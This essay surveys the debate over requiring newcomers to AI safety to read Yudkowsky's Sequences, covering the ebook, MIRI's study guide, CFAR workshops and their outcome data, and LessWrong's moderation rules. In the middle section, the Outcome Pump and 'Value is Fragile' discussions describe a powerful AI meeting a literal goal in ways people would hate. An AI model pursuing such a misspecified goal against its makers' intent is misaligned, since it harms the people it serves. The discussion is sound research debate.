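# Should newcomers to AI safety read Yudkowsky's Sequences before doing research?

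## How the Sequences became expected reading, 2006 to 2015

The Sequences are several hundred essays on reasoning, science, minds and values that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, posted online between 2006 and 2009. He grouped many of them by theme into series he called sequences, and the name came to cover all the essays. Yudkowsky had earlier co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small charity that works on the danger that machines smarter than people will pursue goals people would hate. Researchers use the word "alignment" for the underlying problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The Sequences don't teach machine learning or report experiments on AI systems. People in the field have still told newcomers for years to read them first, though others think this is bad advice.

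Most of the essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about cognitive science written mostly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009, according to the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he founded LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, and the essays moved there. He wrote roughly a post a day for two years. Yudkowsky explains on his website that he worked this way because he could write much faster in a blog format.

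In March 2015 MIRI turned the posts into an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The launch notice, MIRI's *Rationality* (2015), presents it as a more accessible introduction to the ideas behind MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. The book's editor, Rob Bensinger (2015), arranged 333 essays into 26 sequences lettered A to Z. Of these essays, 58 had never belonged to a named sequence. Readers had complained that the original posts had no default order and linked to one another in loops. Bensinger wanted a book that someone could start at page one.

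*Rationality: From AI to Zombies* has six parts, which MIRI calls books, and none is devoted to AI. *Map and Territory* introduces the Bayesian view that beliefs are probabilities that should change with evidence. *How to Actually Change Your Mind* covers confirmation bias and other ways people protect what they already think. *The Machine in the Ghost* covers minds, goals and concepts, and includes a sequence on evolution. *Mere Reality* covers science and the physical world, including a long discussion of quantum mechanics. *Mere Goodness* is about human values and ethics. *Becoming Stronger* combines Yudkowsky's account of his own philosophical mistakes with essays on self-improvement and group rationality.

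### Why begin with reasoning?

Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was the most important problem in the world, and in 2011 he explained why he had written about these topics instead. He had spent a few years trying to get other people involved in the AI problem, with little success, and concluded that he had to explain the basics people needed before they could follow the advanced arguments. These included scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for two thousand victims as for two hundred thousand, and the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feeling it produces. He thought that without such ideas, an audience would go on preferring a charity for sick kittens to research on AI. He also said that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started writing.

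Yudkowsky meant the essays to persuade and recruit people by making the case for alignment research understandable, rather than to prepare them to do the research. To prepare himself for the research, he planned to study mathematics for a year or more, because he expected the next problems to require proofs he could not yet do.

Four years later, in the preface to the ebook *Rationality* (2015), Yudkowsky described the purpose more broadly. He wrote that he had been trying to convey a way of thinking that schools do not teach, and that scientists use in the laboratory but which applies just as well outside it. He said of the attempt, "It didn't work reliably, but it worked sometimes." He also listed five mistakes. The largest was failing to see that practising this way of thinking is harder than learning the theory. He had also used grand abstract problems as examples when everyday ones would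 have been easier to practise on, written too much about belief and too little about action, organised the material badly, and been openly contemptuous of ideas he found stupid.

The first of those admissions matters a lot for deciding what newcomers should read, because if the skill comes from practice, having read the essays is only weak evidence of having it.

### Two samples, one on evidence and one on goals

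Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 wrote down the logic of their trials. If the accused had led a bad life, she was guilty. If she had led a good life, that too proved her guilt, since witches dissemble. Fear in prison counted against her, and so did calm. Yudkowsky's point is that this is a mistake in probability as well as an injustice. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

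P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

where P(H|E) means the probability of H once E has turned up. The belief someone holds now has to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each result is.

Suppose a researcher gives a new safety method a 30% chance of working and a 40% chance of passing a certain test, and would raise the first estimate to 60% after a pass. The average of the possible estimates after the test, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal the current 30%. A pass contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to that average, so a failure must contribute the other 0.06. Since a failure has a 60% chance, the estimate after one must be 0.06 / 0.6, or 10%. A researcher who plans to explain away a failure and stay at 30% has an average future estimate of 42%. That researcher already expects to become more confident, whatever the method is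 like, and so has made a mistake before running the test.

The same calculation shows why confident people should change their minds sharply after an unexpected failure. Suppose someone gives the method a 90% chance, thinks it is 95% likely to pass, and would move to 92% if it passed. They would have to drop to 52% if it failed, because the likely small gain must balance the unlikely large loss.

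None of this mathematics is new. LessWrong's wiki entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists other names for the rule, including the law of total expectation, and anyone who has taken a decent statistics course already knows the theorem. They may not have the habit of applying it to their own arguments, and in his preface, Yudkowsky doubts that reading a short essay creates that habit.

The second sample bears more directly on AI, though it contains none. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. It can't take instructions in English, so you define the goal as your mother's distance from the centre of the building, with a reset becoming less likely the farther away she is. The gas main explodes and hurls her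 body into the air, which meets the goal exactly as you specified it.

If you ask a powerful device to get your mother out of a burning building and forbid explosions, she could still fall from a window and break her neck. You think of each new restriction only after picturing an outcome you dislike. "Get my mother out" sounds like a safe request because a human rescuer would never consider most of these outcomes. You care that she lives, but also about burns, trauma, and who else dies in the rescue. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description of all these judgements exists, but denies that it is short. A powerful device that searches every path to a goal is therefore safe only if it shares all of your criteria, and in that case you hardly need to state a wish.

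The obvious objection in 2026 is that language models understand perfectly well what people mean by such requests. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 saying that this misreads him, because the essay is about how much has to go into what an AI *wants*, not what it can understand or predict. Critics have answered that a machine able to judge outcomes as people do would still make the goal much easier to specify than Yudkowsky suggests. He replies that nobody knows how to make an AI aim at whatever such a judge approves of. He may be right, but his reply depends on a separate argument that isn't in the essay, so a newcomer who reads only this piece gets one premise of a longer case.

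Yudkowsky stated the conclusion of that longer case in *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), where he claims that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. He gives the example of a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of boredom, which might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky rejects the objection that any intelligent being would come to value novelty, arguing that an efficient agent explores only as much as its goal requires and then repeats the best option it has found. He sees human boredom as a particular product of evolution that other minds have no reason to share.

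Yudkowsky writes that this essay's claim depends on 75% of his earlier posts. He declines to summarise them, assumes that the reader knows the arguments, and states the conclusion. The advice to "read the Sequences" plausibly grew out of this approach. It also creates a difficulty for sceptics, who have no compact argument to test and must read a very large number of posts instead.

### The cost, and the first complaints

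According to an early answer to readers of Bensinger's announcement, the ebook has about 600,000 words. At 250 words a minute, that takes 40 hours to read, or a full working week. A collection of 500,000 words would take more than 33 hours. These times are for reading straight through without stopping to think, follow a link or look at the comments.

People were recommending the essays as preparation for joining in well before the ebook existed. In a Hacker News thread of 31 May 2010 about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, adamta (2010) hoped that people were reading the important sequences before commenting much. A LessWrong post of November 2010, *yes a blog*, offered an abridged list for readers with a strong background in mathematics and science. In July 2011 the Rerunning the Sequences series was reposting the old essays in order for discussion. In August 2013 *Engaging First Introductions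 to AI Risk* listed about twenty short pieces, nearly all by Yudkowsky, for people who wanted only the AI argument.

Telling objectors to read the Sequences annoyed people. One LessWrong commenter called it a condescending "Courtier's Reply", the name for telling critics that they have not studied enough to object. A harsher critic put the full set at around a million words and concluded that the advice was a polite way of swearing at someone. But another commenter, who had asked about personal identity in a chat channel, found it more useful to be pointed to one particular sequence than to repeat the argument on the spot, although he still disagreed afterwards.

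Defenders of the norm described it similarly. In the exchange *The point isn't to agree with the stuff, but to be familiar with it*, they asked for familiarity so that the forum would not have to rehash the basics, and said that a good reply links to the sequence that answers the objection. One of them believed that nobody was ever told to read everything. Another regular, who clearly remembered otherwise, had seen "read the sequences" used as a counterargument once in the past week or two and counted that as progress. These are forum users' impressions, and no one seems to have kept a tally. Much of the quarrel seems to come from people hearing a demand to read everything, which would take a newcomer a week, when someone meant only the relevant sequence, which would take an hour.

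The ebook gave the essays a fixed order, but other obstacles remained. One reader had planned to buy copies for friends but decided against it. The reader objected that the text used terms such as "probability distribution" without explaining them, and that it used religion as the example of error so often that a believer would stop reading early. Bensinger agreed about the jargon but answered that the treatment of religion was so much a part of the text that removing it would mean writing a different book.

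The writer Sheon Han came to LessWrong as an outsider in 2015, started with *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, and was hooked by its mixture of science and the humanities (*Rat Traps*, 2024). Rereading the essays years later, Han thought they were forgivable as the work of an author in his twenties, but was put off by their lecturing manner, which Yudkowsky had kept. What readers get from these essays probably depends a lot on their age and taste, which makes it harder to justify requiring them of everyone.

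### What MIRI told aspiring researchers to study

Even MIRI's study guide listed the Sequences near the very end. Nate Soares, then a MIRI researcher, wrote the guide, and MIRI published it shortly before the Sequences came out as an ebook, announcing it as the replacement for Louie Helm's earlier list of recommended courses. *A Guide to MIRI's Research* begins with set theory, then computability and logic, then probability theory, followed by textbooks on probabilistic inference, statistics, machine learning and AI. The research topics come next, most of them in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to reason and pursue goals. The ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, appears after these under "Understanding the Mission", as an account of the philosophy and cognitive science behind MIRI's view of AI.

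The decision theory section of the technical part does include two of Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2008. Soares offers them, along with some posts of his own, to readers who find the main paper too fast. This is much narrower than a general requirement to read all of Yudkowsky's writing.

Soares is also flexible about the textbooks, telling readers to skip what they know, drop a topic that bores them, and replace a textbook they dislike. He means the guide as a way to help people find where they can contribute, "not as an obstacle to that goal". He included a subject only if someone needed it to understand MIRI's current work, so at first he left out even a standard AI textbook. A programmer who was trying to build general AI in his spare time told Soares that this omission made the research irrelevant to people like him. Soares added the textbook, though he compared MIRI's position to that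 of Claude Shannon, who in 1950 did not need to know the programming tricks of the day to describe how a computer could in principle play perfect chess.

The guide soon became outdated. MIRI updated it in March 2019 and June 2022, but neither update moved the Sequences up the list. In 2019 MIRI directed people with a computer science or software background to its new workshops on AI risk and its engineering jobs, and said they needed no prior familiarity with its research. For agent foundations, it passed on MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant's suggestion to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. By the 2022 update, MIRI was hiring less and had stopped running the workshops. It now pointed newcomers to other guides, to the discussions it had published in late 2021, and to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

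Alex Turner is one example of someone who followed the guide. In early 2018 he became convinced that someone had to solve alignment, but he remembered little formal mathematics or computer science. He set out to work through MIRI's list and wrote up each book as he finished it: *Naïve Set Theory*, a standard AI textbook, linear algebra, statistics, two volumes of analysis, reinforcement learning, *Computability and Logic*, and topology. He later did a doctorate in alignment and proved theorems about when agents tend to seek power. In 2022 he and Quintin Pope decided that the classical arguments about alignment had glaring problems, and they proposed a rival account of how minds acquire values.

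Turner's case does not clearly show that textbooks are the better preparation, because he also links to essays from the Sequences. His May 2018 write-up of the statistics textbook links to *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and the 2022 essay setting out his rival theory links to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

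## Rationality workshops as a way into AI safety, 2012 to 2026

Yudkowsky admitted in his preface that practising his way of thinking is harder than learning the theory. CFAR has tried to supply that practice through workshops since 2012. A magazine article excerpted in Isegoria's *The Happiness Code* (2016) says that MIRI provided CFAR's first funding and shared an office with it in Berkeley. Anna Salamon, who often ran CFAR in those years, began working on it at Yudkowsky's suggestion.

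The usual workshop is a retreat of about four and a half days, where some 25 guests share a house, take small classes and try each technique on a problem from their own lives. The first ones were a little shorter: the Wall Street Journal's *More Rational Resolutions* describes three-day workshops, one with 23 participants. According to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), CFAR charged $3,900 a place from 2012 to 2020 and ran about sixty retreats of four days or more. A workshop takes a newcomer about as long as reading the Sequences ebook and costs much more.

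### Three of the techniques

A trigger-action plan pairs an event you are sure to notice with something you will do when it happens. One example is "When I write 'clearly' in a proof, I'll stop and check that step." Psychologists call this an implementation intention. A general resolution to be more careful tends to fail because nothing prompts you to act on it, so the trigger has to be concrete and the action small enough to do at once.

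"Inner simulator" is CFAR's name for the expectations people have without deliberate reasoning, such as that a glass too near the edge of a table will fall. To use it, you imagine a specific outcome and notice whether it surprises you. For example, if you plan to study a textbook every evening, you might imagine that three months have passed and you gave up in the second week. If that doesn't surprise you, the plan is weak, however motivated you feel. You then ask what went wrong, change the plan to deal with the first answer that comes to mind, and repeat until failure would surprise you.

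In double crux, two people who disagree look for a crux they share but disagree about. A crux is a belief that, if you changed it, would change your mind about the main question. Suppose Ann thinks students should spend a month on the Sequences before doing research, and Ben thinks this is a waste. Ann would drop the advice if readers turned out to be no better than other students at spotting bad arguments, and Ben would accept it if they turned out to be much better. They can then look for evidence on that instead of arguing about the month.

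None of this is about AI, and someone could learn all three techniques from CFAR's free handbook. The case for attending a workshop is that people rarely practise what they read unless someone is there with them in person.

### The turn to AI risk

CFAR always hoped that some of the people it trained would go on to work on the world's most important problems. In 2016 it decided to focus on its alumni's work on AI risk. It was already running the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week, MIRI-funded training for prospective AI safety researchers. In September 2016 it held CFAR for Machine Learning researchers, most of an ordinary workshop followed by a day of discussion about alignment. There was also a Workshop on AI Safety Strategy.

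The longest series was AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which CFAR and MIRI ran together about nine times a year from February 2018 until early 2020, with around 15 guests at each workshop. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of reasoning techniques mixed with AI forecasting, competing views of the technical problems, and possible research paths. The organisers paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. They recruited largely from communities whose style of thinking they liked, such as functional programmers.

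CFAR (2017) published case studies of alumni who had gone into AI safety, with guesses at what they would have done otherwise. Scott Garrabrant had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a mathematics student when he attended the 2015 summer programme. He then finished his doctorate in five months and joined MIRI. He thought that without the programme he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken an academic post instead. Jessica Taylor, who had been planning to work at Google, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined MIRI without her workshop. Patrick LaVictoire guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, but warned that he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions.

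These people were already close to the field, and the workshop either sped up their decision or swayed it. They mostly applied the techniques to their careers. Benya Fallenstein, for instance, was reluctant to leave her doctoral programme for MIRI and couldn't say why. She worked out the reasons with a CFAR staff member using goal factoring, a technique in which you list what you get from a course of action and look for other ways to get each thing.

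In 2011 Victoria Krakovna had mainly read about rationality online and had given AI safety little thought. She went to a forerunner of the CFAR workshops, got to know rationalists from Boston, and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival. At its 2015 conference she met the leaders of DeepMind, whose safety team she eventually joined. In her account, the people she met seem to have mattered more than any technique she learned.

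### Counting the alumni who changed course

CFAR also tried to count such cases. It surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and sent a longer version in June 2017, asking whether and how CFAR had increased their good effect on the world. Staff recorded an "increase in expected impact" if they judged that the person was now on a high-impact path, that this path was substantially better than the old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Future work could count if the person was taking concrete steps towards it. Donors had to give $5,000 to effective charities or plan to give 5% of their income.

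CFAR counted 159 of 894 alumni, or about 18%. Many were in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

| Main type of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donating to effective altruist organisations or causes | 32 |
| Preparing for a career in technical AI safety | 28 |
| Effective altruist careers outside technical AI safety | 27 |
| Effective altruist or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
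| Leading or helping local groups and events | 17 |
| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or related summer programmes | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

The 28 people preparing for technical careers did not yet have a job in the field or a track record. Another 13 counted as successes because they had gone to work with CFAR or its sister programmes, which makes the measure slightly circular.

CFAR then scored the size of each increase on a scale from 0.1 to 10 and compared its AI-focused programmes with its ordinary workshops. The AI programmes did 3.7 times as well per attendance if every programme a person attended gets full credit for that person's score, and 2.9 times as well if only the first programme gets the credit. CFAR averaged the two figures to 3.3.

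That ratio is weak evidence of what the AI programmes taught. People apply to a summer programme for AI safety researchers because they are already considering that career, and staff counted entering it as high impact, so the AI programmes would probably have come out ahead even if they had taught nothing. The scale was also crude, since CFAR thought real differences in impact spanned more than two orders of magnitude.

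The figure of 159 could be too low or too high. Roughly half the alumni didn't answer. If none of them changed course, 18% is about right, but if they resembled those who did answer, the true share is about twice that. Staff also put about a quarter of respondents in the "no increase" group because their answers had too little detail to judge. The figure could be too high because there was no control group of similar people who never attended, so the causal part of the claim depends on alumni's guesses about what they would have done otherwise and on the judgement of CFAR's staff.

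CFAR studied some cases more closely by asking 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews. It wrote profiles of 22, leaving out two who didn't reply or didn't want a profile and five whose paths CFAR seemed not to have affected much. The interviewers asked people what they would be doing if they had never met CFAR. This was a sensible question because the answer that flatters the interviewee, that they would be doing something valuable anyway, gives CFAR less credit.

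Twelve of the 22 worked directly on AI safety. All twelve had known about the topic before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. Staff had identified most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. In the wider survey, 32% of the alumni CFAR had recorded as members of the rationality or effective altruism communities before they attended had an increase in expected impact, compared with 14% of the others. Earlier reading and discussion may have prepared people to get more from a workshop, but it is at least as likely that the keenest people do the reading, attend the workshop and take the job. CFAR acknowledged that its predictors were not necessarily causes, and that it might have missed alumni it had drawn away from better work.

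### What changed after a year

CFAR had better data on whether people feel and act differently after a workshop. Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared participants' survey answers from about a week before a workshop with those from about a year later. The workshops ran from February 2014 to April 2015. Of the 196 people who took the first survey, 135 took the second.

Keys gives changes in standard deviations, where a gain of 0.3 would move an average participant to the 62nd percentile of the original group. The largest gain, 0.45, was in how people said they approached projects, such as planning the tasks and thinking about obstacles. Satisfaction with work or study rose by 0.36, conscientiousness by 0.24 and happiness by 0.19. People reported picking up a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days previously. There was no change in income, working hours or the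 number of conversations people had about how to do things better.

The measures most relevant to becoming a better researcher are those of reasoning, and Keys found no significant change in them. He tested for four kinds of error, giving each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards so that nobody benefited from having seen it before. That left too few answers to detect three of the errors at all, so we can't tell from the study whether the workshop reduced them. The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but most people say it can't be determined. Of the participants asked before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those asked afterwards, a difference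 that could easily be chance. In a 2012 survey, 46% of LessWrong users, who hadn't necessarily attended a workshop, got it right.

This study had no control group either, because CFAR would have had to find people willing to attend a workshop and then keep them out for a year. Keys instead checked whether maturing or selective replies could explain the gains. Happiness doesn't normally rise during people's twenties, and conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year. People who took the second survey later had not improved more, as they should have if they were just maturing. When staff pressed participants in the last two workshops until 88% had replied, the average gain was the same as in the whole sample. Bias from self-report is harder to rule out. The biggest improvement was in planning for obstacles, which the workshop also teaches people to approve of, and Keys advises putting less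 weight on that result.

CFAR had run a randomised trial in 2012, which found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems. But the sample was small and the trial measured many outcomes, so some positive results were likely to appear by chance. CFAR still hadn't published the full results when the later study came out.

### A workshop that was also a job interview

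AIRCS was also meant to help MIRI find staff. In 2019 a former postdoctoral researcher in logic, living in France, applied to MIRI for an internship. He had discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's fiction and *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. He passed an online quiz and two interviews, did a paid two-day programming task, and flew to California for the workshop so MIRI could meet him before deciding.

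He liked the company and the food but found much of the programme puzzling. It included classes on the inner simulator and double crux, and sessions of "circling", in which participants talk about what they are feeling in the moment. The instructors asked guests to practise on a real personal problem. His problem was that he needed a job, and the people helping him might have a say in whether he got one. By the end he still didn't know what anyone could concretely do about alignment, or why the staff thought the danger was so great. MIRI turned him down half a week later.

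The recruiter replied publicly that the applicant was smart, programmed well and had done well on the task. He said he had guessed beforehand that the applicant knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, but had thought the gamble worth taking. He said the workshop had confirmed his guess. He agreed that the mixture of roles was awkward and said he wished he knew how to handle it better. He also thought the applicant had misunderstood several things people said, and the applicant accepted that this was possible after such an intense few days.

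This is one man's experience, and he was positive about the trip overall. The format suited others better. One well-known functional programmer who worked with MIRI went to eight or ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to explain AI risk to his colleagues. But the rejected applicant had come to MIRI through the Sequences and then spent four days being taught their techniques, and the recruiter still thought he lacked knowledge of AI safety itself.

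### Salamon's criticism and the new workshops

In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Anna Salamon (2025) criticizes the old workshops more harshly than the applicant did. She writes that she was frightened about AI all the time and that this shaped how she judged guests. She thought they were worth her attention if they had mathematical or programming talent and thought in MIRI-like ways, or if they looked likely to donate or spread the culture. She was too tired to take much interest in people with other skills. She also writes that the staff were trying to do something "to" their guests, many of whom had come wanting that, and that the staff claimed more authority than she now thinks they had earned.

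Donors also pushed CFAR in this direction. Most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Salamon also admits that she sometimes withheld information about how CFAR worked so that outsiders couldn't criticise its plans. This makes the 2017 count look weaker, since the staff who decided which alumni were on a high-impact path used standards she now calls too narrow, and CFAR depended on the result.

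She also thinks people learn less when they only follow advice. A chess player who tries only the moves a friend recommends learns less than one who plays moves that look good to him and sees them fail. She worries that guests who get used to taking instructions about their own minds, because they are promised it will somehow help with AI, may later defer to someone worse.

After 2020 CFAR was mostly inactive, apart from a few events such as four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. It restarted with a pilot workshop in California in November 2025, which it says went quite well, and held a second near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. About two thirds of the material comes from the old curriculum, and fees run from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. CFAR no longer aims to recruit people into AI safety. Salamon reports that guests and instructors were far more relaxed in November,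 though this is mainly her own impression so far.

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years and wrote its handbook, responded to the relaunch announcement by saying he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He believes some of the staff used to put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, though he thinks this caused no problem for at least 95% of participants. He declined to give details, so outsiders have little basis for judging his claim. Other former instructors welcomed the relaunch.

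*My experience of the 2025 CFAR workshop* (2026), by a guest who flew from Australia for the Austin pilot, gives a fair idea of what a visitor might now get. The best classes had about twenty minutes of examples, then forty of practice in pairs with a worksheet. Talking through current research problems with instructors saved the guest at least 20 hours, but the guest could probably have found that advice elsewhere and wasn't sure the trip had been worth the flights. After a reader pointed out that the 2015 study had no control group, the guest suggested comparing CFAR's alumni with people who go to an ordinary rationalist gathering. That would be a good test because it would separate the effect of the techniques from the effect of spending time with other rationalists.

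In June 2026, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced another retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October (*Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, 2026). It probably went ahead, since on 3 December they mentioned "other workshops we've been running recently" when they advertised the next one, for 23 to 27 March 2027. There seems to be no public report of the autumn retreat.

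## The dispute over requiring the Sequences, 2022 to 2026

Unlike CFAR, which could choose who came to its workshops, LessWrong lets anyone open an account. By spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, traffic had doubled in a year. Many of the new users wanted to discuss AI and showed little interest in the forum's standards of argument. On 4 April a moderator announced stricter moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), writing that participants were "expected to have absorbed the set of principles in The Sequences".

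### What the rule asks for

The rule was less strict than that sentence sounds. People could still join a discussion of a specific question without having done the reading, and pick up the norms as they went. The moderator aimed the advice mainly at users who kept getting negative votes, and suggested that they start with the Sequences Highlights, a selection of 50 essays, or read whichever essays looked fun, in any order. A comment under the announcement also allowed "lurking a lot", meaning reading the forum for a long time before posting. If the Highlights essays are of average length for the ebook, they total about 90,000 words, or six hours of reading, compared with 40 hours for the whole book.

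Reading the Sequences out of order seems to work well enough. *PSA*, a LessWrong post, argues that the essays need no fixed order. One reader commented that a few ended like cliffhangers but most stood alone, and that the fiddly part was keeping track of which ones were left.

The moderator separately advised people who wrote weak posts about AI to read about 16 hours of background material, spend about four hours trying to make progress on one small question, and then write up the result. The 16 hours were not meant to be spent on the Sequences. The moderator had yet to compile a reading list, but elsewhere in the comments recommended Scott Alexander's FAQ on superintelligence, an essay by Yudkowsky on why alignment is so hard, and a reply to it by alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The 20 hours of work guaranteed nothing, but would give a moderator enough to judge whether the person's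 work was worth more attention. The moderator was happy to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't put in the time.

In a comment on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator doubted that anyone should have to read all half a million words of the Sequences, because some people say sensible things after reading very little and others don't seem to improve however much they read. But moderators might still reject a post for a mistake that the Sequences would have taught its author to avoid, such as treating an AI too much like a human. After a couple of weeks of checking every new user's comments, the moderators were rejecting about nine a day and finding two or three that met the standard. They also rejected comments for rudeness and bad writing, so these figures don't show how many people fell short because they hadn't read the Sequences.

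In 2026 LessWrong "strongly encourages" newcomers to read the Sequences. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* compares the forum to a mathematics conference, where people will assume you know calculus. It lists *Conservation of Expected Evidence* among the ideas that members expect each other to know, but says newcomers needn't know every idea before they start. In a first post, moderators look for a clear introduction, a grasp of the basics and some awareness of earlier arguments on the topic. They hold posts about AI to a higher standard.

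A newcomer in 2026 may be more likely to break a different rule. The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from submitting any text produced by an AI model. In March 2026 the site lowered the score at which its detector automatically rejects a post, as the moderators explained in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, but did not change the quality standard for new users. That month a new member who was working through the suggested core reading looked at the rejected posts and, in *A Letter to the Editor*, expressed surprise at how many the moderators had turned away as suspected AI writing.

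### Do the essays teach people to reason?

Alignment researchers often have to judge arguments that no experiment can settle yet, so even a clever researcher can stay wrong for years without anything correcting the mistake. Defenders of the Sequences think this makes it unusually important for researchers to notice when they are rationalising, and they think the essays teach this skill.

Quadratic Reciprocity, a pseudonymous member of the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar case in a post urging effective altruists to read the Sequences. When participants in an introductory course on effective altruism that the author once led raised criticisms the author had never considered, the author would think of a convincing reply almost at once and feel very rational doing so. After reading the Sequences, the author came to see this as rationalisation and caught it more often.

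Quadratic Reciprocity's post also cited an estimate by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that only about 50 people in the world could make a case for working on alignment that he wouldn't consider clearly flawed. Quadratic Reciprocity took this as a sign that many people repeat arguments they couldn't have come up with themselves, a failing Yudkowsky describes in his essay *Cached Thoughts*. But the estimate also casts some doubt on how much the essays help. A member of LessWrong's team has said that when the site launched its forum for alignment research, basically everyone in the field had read the Sequences. If Shah is even roughly right, many of those readers still couldn't make the argument well.

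Critics in the same discussion thought people should go to the original sources. One offered a list that included a probability textbook, Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, and the exercise of making 100 forecasts and checking them every week. A defender who had read most of the list replied that it covered less than half of what is in the Sequences and had almost nothing on noticing confusion or how science makes progress. That may well be true, but people who do the forecasting exercise find out when they were wrong, which the essays don't offer. Yudkowsky says in his preface that the lack of practice was the largest flaw in what he wrote.

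How much a reader gains must depend on what they already know. The new user's guide cites a 2014 comment in which Yudkowsky judged 60% of the Sequences to be standard, 25% to be available elsewhere to anyone who searched hard enough, and only 15% to be original. If the word count splits the same way, a well-read person would spend about 24 of the 40 hours on standard material and six on original material. Quadratic Reciprocity had friends versed in philosophy and economics who already knew much of what Quadratic Reciprocity had found novel in the essays. Quadratic Reciprocity still got more insight per hour from the essays than from the works they drew on.

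A philosophy student who had admired the essays as a teenager now found the philosophical parts weak. The student complained that Yudkowsky reinvents existing positions under new names and tends to answer only the weaker criticisms of his favourite theories. His "requiredism", for instance, is what philosophers call compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with a world governed by fixed laws. The student also rejected scientific realism, the view that our best theories describe the world more or less as it is, which another commenter recalled from a survey that most professional philosophers accept. So some of this criticism is disagreement with Yudkowsky's conclusions. The point about reinvention still stands, and it matters for newcomers because they can't look up the objections to a position if they only know Yudkowsky's name for it.

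Some also worried that people who learn probability, evolutionary psychology and the danger of AI from the same engaging author may accept all three together, even though the evidence for each is very different. Quadratic Reciprocity agreed that some people overrate the essays, and knew of a few, but thought that student effective altruism groups never gave the essays a chance.

Nobody in these discussions cited a test of whether people who have read the essays reason better than similar people who haven't. CFAR studied people who learned related techniques in person and found no significant change in their reasoning, though its tests were too small to rule one out. Quadratic Reciprocity later wrote that the post "got some flak" and might not have persuaded anyone, but was by then even more convinced of the advice and would recommend the Sequences to ambitious young people over anything written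 by effective altruists.

### Do they explain the danger from AI?

A second defence is that the essays explain the reasoning behind the concern about AI. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum couldn't find AI risk in the list of sequences. A defender replied that explaining where the concern comes from was the main purpose of the project, and that the subject comes up every two or three posts in the later essays. The defender added that most conversations with newcomers to alignment over the previous five years had consisted of summarising posts from the Sequences, and that this had become annoying.

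When asked for specifics, the defender named eight essays, including *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, *Value is Fragile* and *That Alien Message*, and warned that the choice was somewhat random. Eight essays of average length take about an hour to read, which is a good reason to read those eight. The other three hundred or so are harder to justify unless the general lessons about reasoning are worth the time by themselves.

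The critic preferred newer introductions by writers such as Joe Carlsmith, Richard Ngo and Ajeya Cotra, which set out the argument about AI directly. Another defender thought most of these, though not Ngo's, were substantially wrong, and objected that they give readers very little chance to test or build on their own beliefs. This is an odd advantage to claim for the Sequences, because *Value is Fragile* relies on so many earlier posts.

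Yudkowsky also wrote the essays before deep learning took over the field. One LessWrong commenter argues that they rely on strong assumptions about how the brain works, and so about what AI would be like, and that these assumptions have aged badly. The moderator who announced the 2023 rule expected people to have absorbed the Sequences for general discussion, but the reading suggested for posts about AI was mostly later work.

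### Shared background, or a filter?

Moderators mainly argued that discussions never reach anything new if each one has to start with the same few objections from newcomers, such as that someone could just unplug a dangerous computer. They also said that the people with the most to contribute stop replying. One commenter estimated that forum members had already spent hundreds or thousands of hours on some of these objections. One long-standing reader admitted to ignoring most posts because replying so often meant explaining something that anyone who had read the Sequences would find obvious.

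Portia, a commenter who also worked in academia, found this hard to take from a community that complained of being ignored by universities for its own lack of credentials. She made three points against a high bar:

- Explaining an idea to outsiders is a good way to discover that it has a hole in it.
- Newcomers who don't know LessWrong's canon often know other things that LessWrong needs.
- The canon is long, scattered and partly out of date, so academic knowledge is easier to get into.

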